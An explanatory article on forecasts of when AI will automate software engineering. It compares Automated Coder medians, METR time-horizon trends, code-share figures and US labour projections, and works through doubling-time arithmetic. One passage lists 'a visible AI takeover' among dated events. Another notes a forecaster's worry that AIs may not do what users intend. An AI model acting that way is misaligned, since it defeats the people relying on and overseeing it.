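# When Will AI Replace Software Engineers? Planning for Two Years or Ten

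## What a forecast of automated software engineering predicts

Software engineering is the work of designing, writing, testing and maintaining computer programs. AI systems already do part of it, and forecasts of when they will do the rest range from a few months to never. The date matters most to people who must make plans before it is known. A student who began a computing degree in the autumn of 2026 will look for a first job in 2030. If most programming jobs disappear by 2028, the occupation will have shrunk before the student reaches it, so it makes sense to change plans now. If they disappear by 2036, the student can still get about six years of paid work from the degree. A mid-career engineer who believed the early date would save hard and start looking for another occupation this winter, while one who believed the later date could reasonably stay put. A labour ministry that needs,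 say, three years to pass a law and open a retraining scheme is too late for 2028 but has plenty of time before 2036.

None of them can use a date without knowing which event it belongs to.

### Four events that share a headline

"AI replaces programmers" can mean at least four different events: AI writes most of the code, AI finishes whole software projects, AI becomes good enough that a company could do without its engineers, or engineers lose work. These need not happen in that order, and in December 2026 they are at very different stages.

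AI already writes most of the code at some leading AI companies. In April, Google (2026) said AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the output. Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its own software in May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Elsewhere the share is nearer half. Cross (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, takes the 47% figure from a survey by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. The software company Sonar reported 42% for 2025, but its respondents were estimating the code that AI "generated or significantly assisted", a looser category, so the two figures don't show a trend. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

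An engineer can keep a full-time job while AI writes all the code. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had not edited a line of code by hand since November. He still checked the code, because someone had to make sure it was correct and safe.

Whether AI can finish a whole project depends heavily on how easily someone can check the result. The usual measure of what AI can finish is its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate such as 50%. The research organisation METR estimates it from a suite of test tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check at around 20 times that on METR's suite. Rewriting a program in a faster language would be such a task,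 since anyone can run the old and new versions side by side. On tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's suite.

The gap is easier to see in hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for at least 16 hours. Twenty times that is 320 hours, or eight working weeks, while a half or a third of it is five to eight hours, a working day at most. The hours are probably longer now that newer models have come out, but the ratio explains how one observer can watch an AI finish a two-month project while another watches it fail at a two-day one. AI now finishes whole projects when the work is easily checked, but it is much less dependable on ordinary company work.

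The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts a milestone it calls the Automated Coder (AC). Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AC as the point at which a company building artificial general intelligence would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The milestone is reached when the leading company would prefer this, even if no company actually lays off its engineers.

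A company might still want both engineers and AI after AC arrives. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate that coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, will be about 20x at that point. Suppose engineers without AI produce 100 units of working code a month. When AC arrives, AI without engineers would also produce roughly 100, and the two together would produce 2,000. A company that dismissed its engineers then would lose 95% of its output. The advantage of keeping them may shrink fast as models improve, but forecasting when AC arrives is different from forecasting when mass dismissals will happen.

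On the public evidence, AC has not arrived. In August, Kokotajlo estimated current uplift at 2x. Anthropic's employees estimated it at 4x in an internal survey in April, though Lifland and his co-authors think employees probably overestimate. In September, Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). It rated none of that work as fully autonomous (EconoTimes, *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*, 2026).

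The same forecasters also date other milestones, which are easy to confuse. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would rather use on its own than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. This forecast is about research inside AI companies, not about when banks will dismiss their programmers.

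Most people care most about displacement, the loss of jobs or of openings for newcomers because AI does the work, but it is hard to show that AI caused a particular loss. In February 2026 the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs, and its founder Jack Dorsey cited AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, point out that Block had more than tripled its headcount during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. They also report that since March 2025, New York State has given employers filing notice of a mass layoff a box to tick if AI was involved. By late May 2026 one company, Nespresso, had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers.

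That figure is probably a lower bound. Employers may have reasons to leave the box blank, and layoff notices don't cover graduates who were never hired. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves hold that AI affects jobs more through slower hiring than through layoffs. Some displacement may well be under way, though most programming jobs remain. Displacement can also happen before AC, since executives can cut staff because they expect capable AI.

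### What engineers do besides write code

AI can write 80% of a company's code without making 80% of its engineers redundant, partly because writing code is a smaller share of the job than outsiders think. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics says of developers, in *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, that writing code "is not their primary responsibility". Developers find out what users need, design a program, and plan how its pieces will fit together. They also recommend upgrades to customers' existing systems, document the program for future maintainers, and keep it running after release.

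Narayanan and Kapoor describe such work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering. They argue that AI compresses the executing layer, but that better models alone will not overcome the resistance of the other two. The AI Futures Project disagrees with the second claim. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and that work includes deciding what to build.

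The evidence so far fits the sandwich, which both camps would expect while the AI is still short of that level. If writing code takes 30% of an engineer's week and AI cuts that time to nothing, the other 70% remains, so the engineer gets through 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4 times, as much work. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law. When one step of a process speeds up, the next slowest step limits the whole process. The Next Web reported that Anthropic has run into this limit, and that its slow step is now human review of the code Claude writes.

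*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found the same thing across 718 firms. It compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using records of 300 million work events such as code changes and calendar entries. Coding productivity rose, but with AI agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of code updates needed revision, and the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment.

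### Who counts as a programmer

US statistics do not count software engineers separately. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats them as a type of software developer, one who takes a broad view of a project and plans the order of work. It does count computer programmers separately from developers. Programmers, according to the Bureau's *Computer Programmers*, turn the designs of developers and engineers into instructions that a computer can follow. The Bureau notes that the two jobs overlap in some businesses.

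| Occupation | Main work | US jobs | Projected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | Establish what users need; design and maintain software | 1,717,800 (2025) | +10% by 2035 |
| Quality assurance analysts and testers | Plan and run tests; report defects | 187,600 (2025) | +6% by 2035 |
| Computer programmers | Turn designs into code; test and fix it | 121,200 (2024) | −6% by 2034 |

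There are about fourteen developers for every worker officially classed as a programmer. A forecast that "most programming jobs" will disappear means a loss of at least 61,000 American jobs if it refers to these programmers, and at least 859,000 if it refers to developers. The larger loss by 2035 would contradict the Bureau's projection of growth.

News stories on programmers' jobs tend to concern the small group. In March 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that US programming jobs had fallen to about half their peak of more than 700,000 in the early 2000s. It explained that software developers were a different occupation, projected to grow 17% from 2023 to 2033. The Bureau's projection for developers has since dropped to 10%. Half of 700,000 is around 350,000, nearly three times the Bureau's count of 121,200, so the two counts probably come from different surveys.

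### How forecasters state a date

Forecasters usually spread probability over many years and report a few points from that distribution. The median is the date by which they give the event a 50% chance of having happened. The mode, or modal year, is the single year they think most likely. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates by which they give it a 10% and a 90% chance, so they would consider it surprisingly early before the first date and surprisingly late after the second.

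The mode and the median can lie years apart. Here is an invented forecast for some event, AC for instance:

| Year | Chance that it happens in this period | Chance that it has happened by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 13% | 33% |
| 2029 | 12% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031 | 7% | 62% |
| 2032 | 5% | 67% |
| 2033 | 4% | 71% |
| 2034 | 4% | 75% |
| 2035 | 3% | 78% |
| 2036 | 2% | 80% |
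| 2037–2046 | 10% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | |

The mode, or most likely single year, is 2027, but the forecaster gives it only a 20% chance. The median is mid-2030, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%. The 10th percentile is mid-2027 and the 90th is the end of 2046. The forecast has no average date because it assigns some probability to "never", which is one reason to prefer medians.

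The gap arises because the event can come only a little earlier than the most likely year but can come decades later. Real forecasts are lopsided in this way too. Eli Lifland's August 2026 forecast for AC had a 10th percentile in June 2027, a median in January 2030 and a 90th percentile in October 2070. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues named *AI 2027* (2025), the best-known scenario in the field, after the year they considered most likely. Their medians were somewhat later, and the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* largely criticizes newspapers for confusing the most likely year with the median.

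The right-hand column is more useful for decisions than any single date. On the invented numbers, there is an even chance that the event happens before the student graduates in mid-2030. The ministry faces a one-in-three chance that it happens by the end of 2028 and a four-in-five chance that it happens by the end of 2036.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows AI down

Some forecasts are also conditional on the pace of AI development. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead clarified that their dates hold only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The November forecast likewise assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but the same post urges companies to pause frontier development or at least to pace it, which would break that assumption. Anthropic has also proposed a verifiable global mechanism for slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI.

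A reader who thinks a slowdown is possible needs to adjust a forecast that assumes none. Suppose the invented table assumes no slowdown, and the reader sees a 30% chance that governments or companies will hold AI back enough to push the event beyond 2036. The chance that it has happened by the end of 2030 then falls from 55% to 0.7 × 55%, or about 39%. The median becomes early 2034, more than three years later than in the table, because the table's running total reaches 71.4% then and 0.7 × 71.4% is 50%. Two people who quote 2030 and 2034 may therefore agree about the technology and disagree only about how likely governments or companies are to slow it down.

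## Comparing the forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

Before comparing two forecasts, it helps to write down five things about each: the event, the statistic, the conditions, the date the forecaster made it, and the forecaster's stake in the answer. A headline usually includes one or two of these, and finding the others normally takes a few minutes with the original post.

The AI Futures Project's update of 10 November dates the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher, a milestone for research inside AI companies. Its title puts the "intelligence explosion" in 2027, though, and a reader could easily take that to mean the end of programming jobs. Lifland and colleagues describe their date only as "likely", which could mean 55% or 90%, and they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The post came out five days after METR published an estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about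 twice as fast as its historical rate, and the forecasters name that estimate as the biggest influence on them. The group doesn't sell AI, but it became known for a scenario set in 2027 and uses the new forecast to argue for a pause.

### Where forecasts are hard to pin down

The main difficulty in comparing these forecasts is that they date different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that people now date when they talk about AI "timelines", including the development of a system with particular capabilities, the moment when humans drop out of AI research, a visible AI takeover, and everyone's death. Only one of the six, some impact in the physical world, could include a lost programming job. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", so he disagrees with the AI Futures Project by less than the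 tone of the two posts suggests.

Some forecasts are ratios rather than dates. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting firm that co-wrote the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the other forecasters on the project expected. (A superhuman coder is similar to the Automated Coder but somewhat stronger.) To turn that ratio into a year, a reader has to choose one of those forecasters to compare with. If that forecaster expected superhuman coders in spring 2028, three years after *AI 2027* came out, FutureSearch would have expected them in spring 2034, nine years after. The ratio dates from 2025, and FutureSearch may well have changed its forecast since.

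Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published a set of median forecasts in the spring of 2026 and warned that his views were not very stable, since he had changed them moderately in the week before. He kept the exact figures because he suspected that rounding would make them slightly worse. That is sensible for a forecaster, but the difference between "early 2031" and "late 2030" is not a reliable basis for a plan.

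Stake is the hardest entry to use. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making the prediction but judges it unlikely to come true. Anthropic sells AI, and an early date makes its product look more valuable, but some of its statements are still useful evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, cites Anthropic's S-1, the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic stated there that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold is roughly AI capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Investors can sue over false statements in an S-1, so this one deserves more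 weight than a remark in an interview. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

People without a product to sell also have a stake in these forecasts. AI safety groups get more attention when dangerous AI seems close, and academics known for doubting fast change have reputations to protect.

These forecasts are also not fully independent. Kokotajlo says he partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt on one of the main inputs to his August forecast. Cotra's post thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help, and Redwood's post on Anthropic thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland. They may all be right, but their agreement amounts to perhaps one and a half independent opinions rather than four.

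### The forecasts side by side

In August, Lifland and colleagues published separate Automated Coder forecasts for each author. The table compares them with the other main forecasts, with all five entries for each. It also includes Karthik Tadepalli, who at first accepted most of METR's findings and then argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that other forecasters had overreacted to them.

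| Forecaster | Event | Figure | Conditions | Made | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median November 2027; 90% by April 2030 | AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible | August 2026 | Known for *AI 2027*; campaigns for a slowdown |
| AI Futures Project: Halstead | Automated Coder | Median January 2029; 90% by January 2050 | Same | August 2026 | Same group |
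| AI Futures Project: Lifland | Automated Coder | Median January 2030; 90% by October 2070 | Same | August 2026 | Same group |
| Lifland and colleagues, jointly | Superhuman AI Researcher | "Likely" in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 | Same group |
| Lifland and colleagues, jointly | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Same | November 2026 | Same group |
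| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Slowdown would lengthen it | November 2026 | Newsletter writer who wants more time for safety |
| Tadepalli | AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | Not likely by the end of 2027 | — | November 2026 | Newsletter writer; had endorsed METR's findings |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | AI research and development parity | 30% by the end of 2028; median early 2031 | Ordinary regulation, but probably no aggressive slowdown | Spring 2026 | Works on AI safety |
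| FutureSearch | Superhuman coder | About three times as long as its co-forecasters expected | — | 2025 | Sells forecasting |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 | — | 2025 | Sells AI and is preparing to sell shares |
| US Bureau of Labor Statistics | Number of software developers employed | +10% from 2025 to 2035 | — | Newest projection | No commercial interest |
| US Bureau of Labor Statistics | Number of computer programmers employed | −6% from 2024 to 2034 | — | One base year older | No commercial interest |
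| Narayanan and Kapoor | Mass replacement of software engineers | Will not follow from capability alone | Holds even as models improve | 2026 | Known as sceptics of fast change |

Greenblatt takes the term "parity" in his row from Cotra. An AI company reaches parity in research and development when it would do better to dismiss all the humans doing that work than to go back to the AI of 2020. People may still be useful at that point. Greenblatt also forecasts full automation, a stricter event, when dismissing everyone would slow the work by only about 5%. He gives full automation perhaps a 26% chance by the end of 2028, against 30% for parity, so the choice between these two definitions hardly matters, though other choices matter a great deal.

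### Matching the events

These forecasters look much further apart than they are when their dates are quoted without the events they refer to. Kokotajlo has published a median of November 2027 and Greenblatt one of late 2034, seven years later. But Greenblatt's date is for AI that could keep the whole AI industry running and win wars without people, which includes mining, construction and fully autonomous manufacturing. His median for AI research and development alone is early 2031. Cotra's medians, as Greenblatt reports them, were early 2030 for research and mid-2032 for production. So Cotra and Greenblatt were about a year apart on research, while each had a gap of at least two years between their own two dates. Comparing Cotra's research date with Greenblatt's late 2034 date would give a gap of nearly five years, mostly because the dates are for different events.

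The seven-year gap shrinks when the forecasts compared are for similar events. Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder and Greenblatt's for parity are a little over three years apart, and parity is the harder of the two. Within the AI Futures Project, the three August medians for the Automated Coder span 26 months.

Medians are still hard to compare when one forecaster has a much longer tail than another, so it is usually better to compare the chances they give to the same event by the same date. The figures below are chances that the Automated Coder arrives by the end of 2028 and by the end of 2036, roughly two and ten years from now. Where a forecaster published only a few points, the figures assume a straight line between them. For example, Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030, 29 months later. The end of 2028 falls 14 months into that period, which gives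 50 + 40 × 14/29, or about 69%. Straight lines probably understate the chances in the early years, because forecasts of this kind usually put less probability on the later ones.

| Forecaster | Automated Coder by end of 2028 | Automated Coder by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo (August) | about 69% | over 90% |
| Halstead (August) | 50% | about 81% |
| Greenblatt (spring) | 39% | over 50% |
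| Lifland (August) | about 35% | at least 57% |

Greenblatt's 39% comes from *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a summary of his post, and is somewhat less certain than the other figures. His ten-year figure follows from his median for parity, and he expects parity to arrive later than the Automated Coder.

Every forecaster in this group thinks a two-year date is possible, but none is certain of it. A student or a ministry may need many of the same precautions for a 35% chance of an event as for a 69% chance, even though the two medians are November 2027 and January 2030.

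The AI Futures forecasters differ mainly in how far they trust their shared model. AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo stayed close to the model's output, partly because three ways of running it gave him similar dates. Lifland pushed his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and for the chance that good training data will be harder to get than the model assumes. Halstead worries that AIs may write code well but judge evidence badly or not do what their users intend. Companies would then still need people to watch them, even if their coding improved further.

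The first table also compares forecasts made at different times. The August medians came before METR's estimate, and the AI Futures Project's November forecast came after it. A company with an AI able to replace its researchers could presumably also replace its programmers, since AI research involves a lot of programming. If so, the November forecast implies that everyone who signed it saw better-than-even odds of the Automated Coder by the end of 2027. That includes Lifland, whose August median was January 2030. Greenblatt's and Cotra's medians are from the spring, so a fair comparison with the November forecast would need new ones from both.

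As Greenblatt explains, the median gap between two events, such as AI automating AI research and AI automating office work in general, can be much shorter than the difference between their median dates. Suppose the wait for one milestone is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9 years, and the further wait for the next is independently 1, 2 or 9 years with the same odds. Adding the two waits gives nine equally likely totals: 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18. The median wait is 2 years for the first milestone and 10 for the second, a difference of 8 years, although the median gap between them is only 2. In Greenblatt's own forecast, the medians for research parity and for AI that beats top experts at remote work differ by about 3.5 years, but his median for the actual gap, if parity comes before 2035, is about 1.75. Anyone who hopes to start retraining when AI companies automate their own research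 should plan on the shorter figure.

### One forecaster who expects both two years and ten

Halstead's August forecast is the clearest case of one person's range covering both dates in the title. The model gave him a 70% chance of the Automated Coder arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. These lower figures and his published percentiles give the following distribution.

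| Period | Chance that the Automated Coder arrives in it | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 and 2028 | 40% | 50% |
| 2029 | 10% | 60% |
| 2030 to 2034 | 20% | 80% |
| 2035 to 2049 | 10% | 90% |
| 2050 or later, or never | 10% | |

If the Automated Coder has still not arrived in January, the 10% in the top row drops to zero, and each of the other rows grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.9 to bring the total back to 100%. Halstead's forecast is then a 44% chance of arrival in the next two years, about 35% in the eight years after that, and 21% at some later date or never. The middle figure spreads the 2035–2049 chance evenly over its fifteen years. These numbers leave out the November evidence, which moved him towards earlier dates, and assume that nobody slows AI down.

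With the same 30% chance of a slowdown as in the earlier example, the probabilities become 31% within two years, 24% in the following eight years, and 45% later or never. Even a single forecaster's estimates, adjusted for one plausible political uncertainty, give substantial probability to all three outcomes.

Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback in case they don't.

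### The disagreement that is left

Most of the disagreement about when AI will automate an AI company's engineering work disappears when we compare forecasts with matching events, dates and conditions. The forecasters' medians still differ by a couple of years, but none of them would be surprised if another turned out to be right. They disagree much more about what will happen next to engineers' jobs and to AI's abilities outside AI companies.

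Tadepalli objects that METR's measurement of how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic doesn't show whether an AI that automates AI research will soon master everything else. People who expect slow progress usually argue that it won't, because AI companies would have to collect data from other kinds of work, where success is harder to measure. He argues that METR's report gave anyone who held that view in October no reason to change it. He finds this bottleneck plausible but admits that he hasn't thought about it enough to argue the case. He also thinks computing power for experiments probably caused some of Anthropic's acceleration, which would make the speed-up weaker evidence about AI itself.

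He seems right about what METR's evidence covers, but the argument is weaker for software engineers than for most professions. The work that AI companies are automating is itself largely software engineering, so AI wouldn't have to learn a wholly new field to replace a bank's programmer. It would still have to learn about the bank's old systems, its regulators and what its staff want. That is a real obstacle, but a smaller one than AI would face in a field like nursing.

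The dispute about jobs is wider, and the forecasts in the table mostly measure different things. Halstead's even chance of an Automated Coder by January 2029 concerns what an AI company would prefer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects how many people will have jobs, and its figures imply about 1.89 million American software developers in 2035, some 172,000 more than in 2025, and about 7,300 fewer computer programmers by 2034. Both forecasts could come true. If AI can do the work by 2029 but companies still need people to decide what to build and to take responsibility for it, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the number of developers could still grow. If companies stop needing those people, the Bureau's projection will be badly wrong. The Bureau gives no range around its figure, so readers can't tell how likely it thinks that is.

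Someone who predicts that AI will be able to do the job in 2028 and someone who predicts more developers in 2035 may agree about every row of the capability forecasts. They disagree about whether employers will still want human engineers once AI can do the engineering.

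## Calculating a date from trends

Most dates for capable AI come from extending a trend. The forecaster picks a quantity that has grown at a fairly steady rate, decides what level of it would amount to the event, and works out how many times it must double to get there:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current level)

If the quantity is at 10 today and the event requires 80, it has to double three times. At six months per doubling, that takes a year and a half. A forecaster can get the current level, the required level or the doubling time wrong, and some of these errors change the forecast more than others. Estimating the current level at half its true value adds only one doubling to the wait, however far off the target is, while estimating the doubling time at twice its true value doubles the whole wait.

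Forecasters of automated software engineering have used three quantities in this way: METR's time horizon, coding uplift, and the revenue of AI companies.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The method comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). AI agents could usually do the individual steps of a job but struggled to string many together, so METR sorted tasks by how long they take a person. That length strongly predicted whether an AI would succeed.

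*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure as it stood this year. METR starts with 228 software tasks, such as writing a function or training a program to sort things into categories. Each task has written instructions and an automatic scorer that marks the result as a success or a failure. METR times software engineers on each task, typically over about four attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. For the 29% of tasks without usable times, often because too few people succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate. Each AI then attempts the tasks on its own, several times over, and the time it takes doesn't count.

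METR next fits a curve for each AI, which gives the chance of success on a task of any length:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α is the AI's ability, and β is how fast its chances fall as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the task's length cuts the odds of success by the same proportion.

Suppose a hypothetical AI has even odds of success on 16-hour tasks, and its odds fall by 45% each time the task length doubles. On 8-hour tasks its odds are 1 ÷ 0.55, or 1.8 to 1, which is a 65% chance. On 4-hour tasks they are 3.3 to 1, or 77%. They reach 4 to 1, an 80% chance, at about 3.2 hours. The same curve therefore gives this AI a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and an 80% time horizon of about 3.2 hours.

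An AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours succeeds on about half of 16-hour tasks, and it seems to mostly succeed or mostly fail on any particular one. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated attempts at a task were independent, an AI would get the same result on every attempt in about 60% of cases. The actual share is 83%. An employer who finds out which tasks an AI can do will therefore see it succeed on those more than half the time.

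Finally, METR plots each leading AI's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height, and draws a straight line through the points. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. METR does not use release dates to fit the curves, so the steady growth it observed is not built into the method.

The slope of the trend depends on its starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision that introduced the 228 tasks, estimates a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. Part of the speedup came from the revision itself. The new tasks cut the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised that of the newer GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

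### The November 2026 results

By 2026 the best models could do nearly everything in METR's suite. METR responded on 20 November with tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The Information, as cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the length of task leading models can finish is still doubling about every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

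Horizons grow tenfold in a year if they double every 3.6 months, and a little over threefold at the older pace of seven months. A weakness of the new figure is that most of the human times behind it are estimates. That was already true of the longest tasks in January, when METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Paying several engineers to spend a month each on the same task would be expensive, and some would fail.

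METR also added tests on work that has no answer key. In one, the models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged whether they would use them and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated the evaluation designs of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Sayash Kapoor, who with Narayanan doubts that better models alone will replace engineers, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

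The gap is likely due to how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer within seconds. It works less well for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Epoch AI, a research group, found acceleration on three measures of AI progress, which were also concentrated in programming and mathematics.

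In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on work from its employees than on METR's original tasks. The investor Ramez Naam estimated the difference using data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Faisal, the 80% time horizon on real work is about 9 minutes for Google's models and 16 minutes for OpenAI's, while estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

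### From a time horizon to a date

Suppose the leading AI had an 80% horizon of 3 hours in April 2026. The invented curve above gives about that figure for a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the minimum METR reported for Claude Mythos Preview. Suppose too that an AI counts as able to do an engineer's work when it can finish a year-long project, about 2,000 working hours, 80% of the time. Going from 3 hours to 2,000 is a 667-fold increase, or 9.4 doublings. A stricter threshold of three working years would require 11 doublings.

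| Target at 80% success | Doublings from 3 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.4 | February 2029 | October 2031 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 11.0 | July 2029 | September 2032 |

Tripling the target delays the date by less than a year in either column, while using the longer doubling time delays it by about three years. Much of the disagreement about timelines is therefore about whether the pace since 2024 will last.

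Early in 2026, one commentator argued in *METR Time Horizons* that horizons had been growing fast because companies were putting a rising share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, and that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 once that share was already large. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months until the end of 2027 and every seven months after that, the one-year target moves from February 2029 to early 2030.

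Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, argues the opposite. An AI that can reliably notice its mistakes and recover from them can keep working on a task of any length, so beyond some point each doubling of its time horizon should come more easily than the last. He thinks this has already started on software tasks that are easy to check. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the horizon reaches the one-year target in March 2028. On the same assumption, it becomes infinite in April 2029, which would mean only that task length no longer limited the AI.

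The table is based on the assumption that the 80% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon, which is the one METR's headline doubling time describes. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explained that it does not estimate the two horizons independently, because its curve has only two adjustable numbers. An AI that improves on the hardest tasks can even get a lower 80% horizon, because the fitted curve flattens. On real projects, the gap between the two horizons could become large. In the spring, Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on easily checked software tasks would reach years or decades, while the 90% horizon would be more like hours or days. The horizon at a higher success rate matters more to an employer who needs reliable work, but there is less evidence for it.

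No one knows which time horizon would amount to the Automated Coder either, and the AI Futures Project considers it unclear whether any finite horizon would. A year-long project is a reasonable choice, but a forecaster who chooses a month, about 167 hours, needs only 5.8 doublings and gets January 2028 at the fast pace.

### How far errors in the chart would move the date

Several statisticians and amateurs reanalysed METR's data this autumn. The errors they found in the horizon look large, but correcting them shifts the forecast date by relatively few months.

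*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) questioned METR's practice of treating the average time humans take on each task as exactly known. That average may be based on only a few attempts, and METR excludes failed ones. Allowing for the uncertainty widens the error ranges around the AIs' horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, because tasks that some engineers fail are harder than the successful times suggest. If METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual engineers typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

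At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by about four months. Correcting for failed attempts makes the date one to two months earlier. A 10% error in the doubling time shifts February 2029 by about three months, assuming nothing else changes. One possible bias could have a larger effect, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test it. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, which would distort the slope of the trend as well as its level.

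Nguyen and Fithian's main objection is that human time is not a consistent measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Using data from 26 AIs on the 228 tasks, they built a model in which difficulty can rise unevenly with task length, and it predicted held-out results better than the baseline on all twelve of their measures. In their model, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI whose horizon grew from 3 to 30 minutes therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both moved the same distance on METR's chart.

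Today's leading models are far beyond that flat stretch, so it doesn't directly change the calculation above, but there may be others. Nobody has good data on tasks of several hundred hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily there. Over a flat stretch, a small improvement could raise horizons sharply, and over a steep one, horizons could stall while AIs kept getting better. Reassuringly, they also found that METR's horizons closely track ability. Their model gives each AI an ability score, then converts it into a time horizon. When they skipped the conversion and only rescaled the scores, the result followed METR's horizons almost exactly. So METR's chart is probably a good record of how AI ability has grown, even if the hours on its axis are unreliable.

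*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that four reasonable growth curves fit METR's results about equally well but give different forecasts. It also estimates that METR's 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten. An error that large, in either direction, would move the date by only a year at the fast pace and nearly two years at the slow one.

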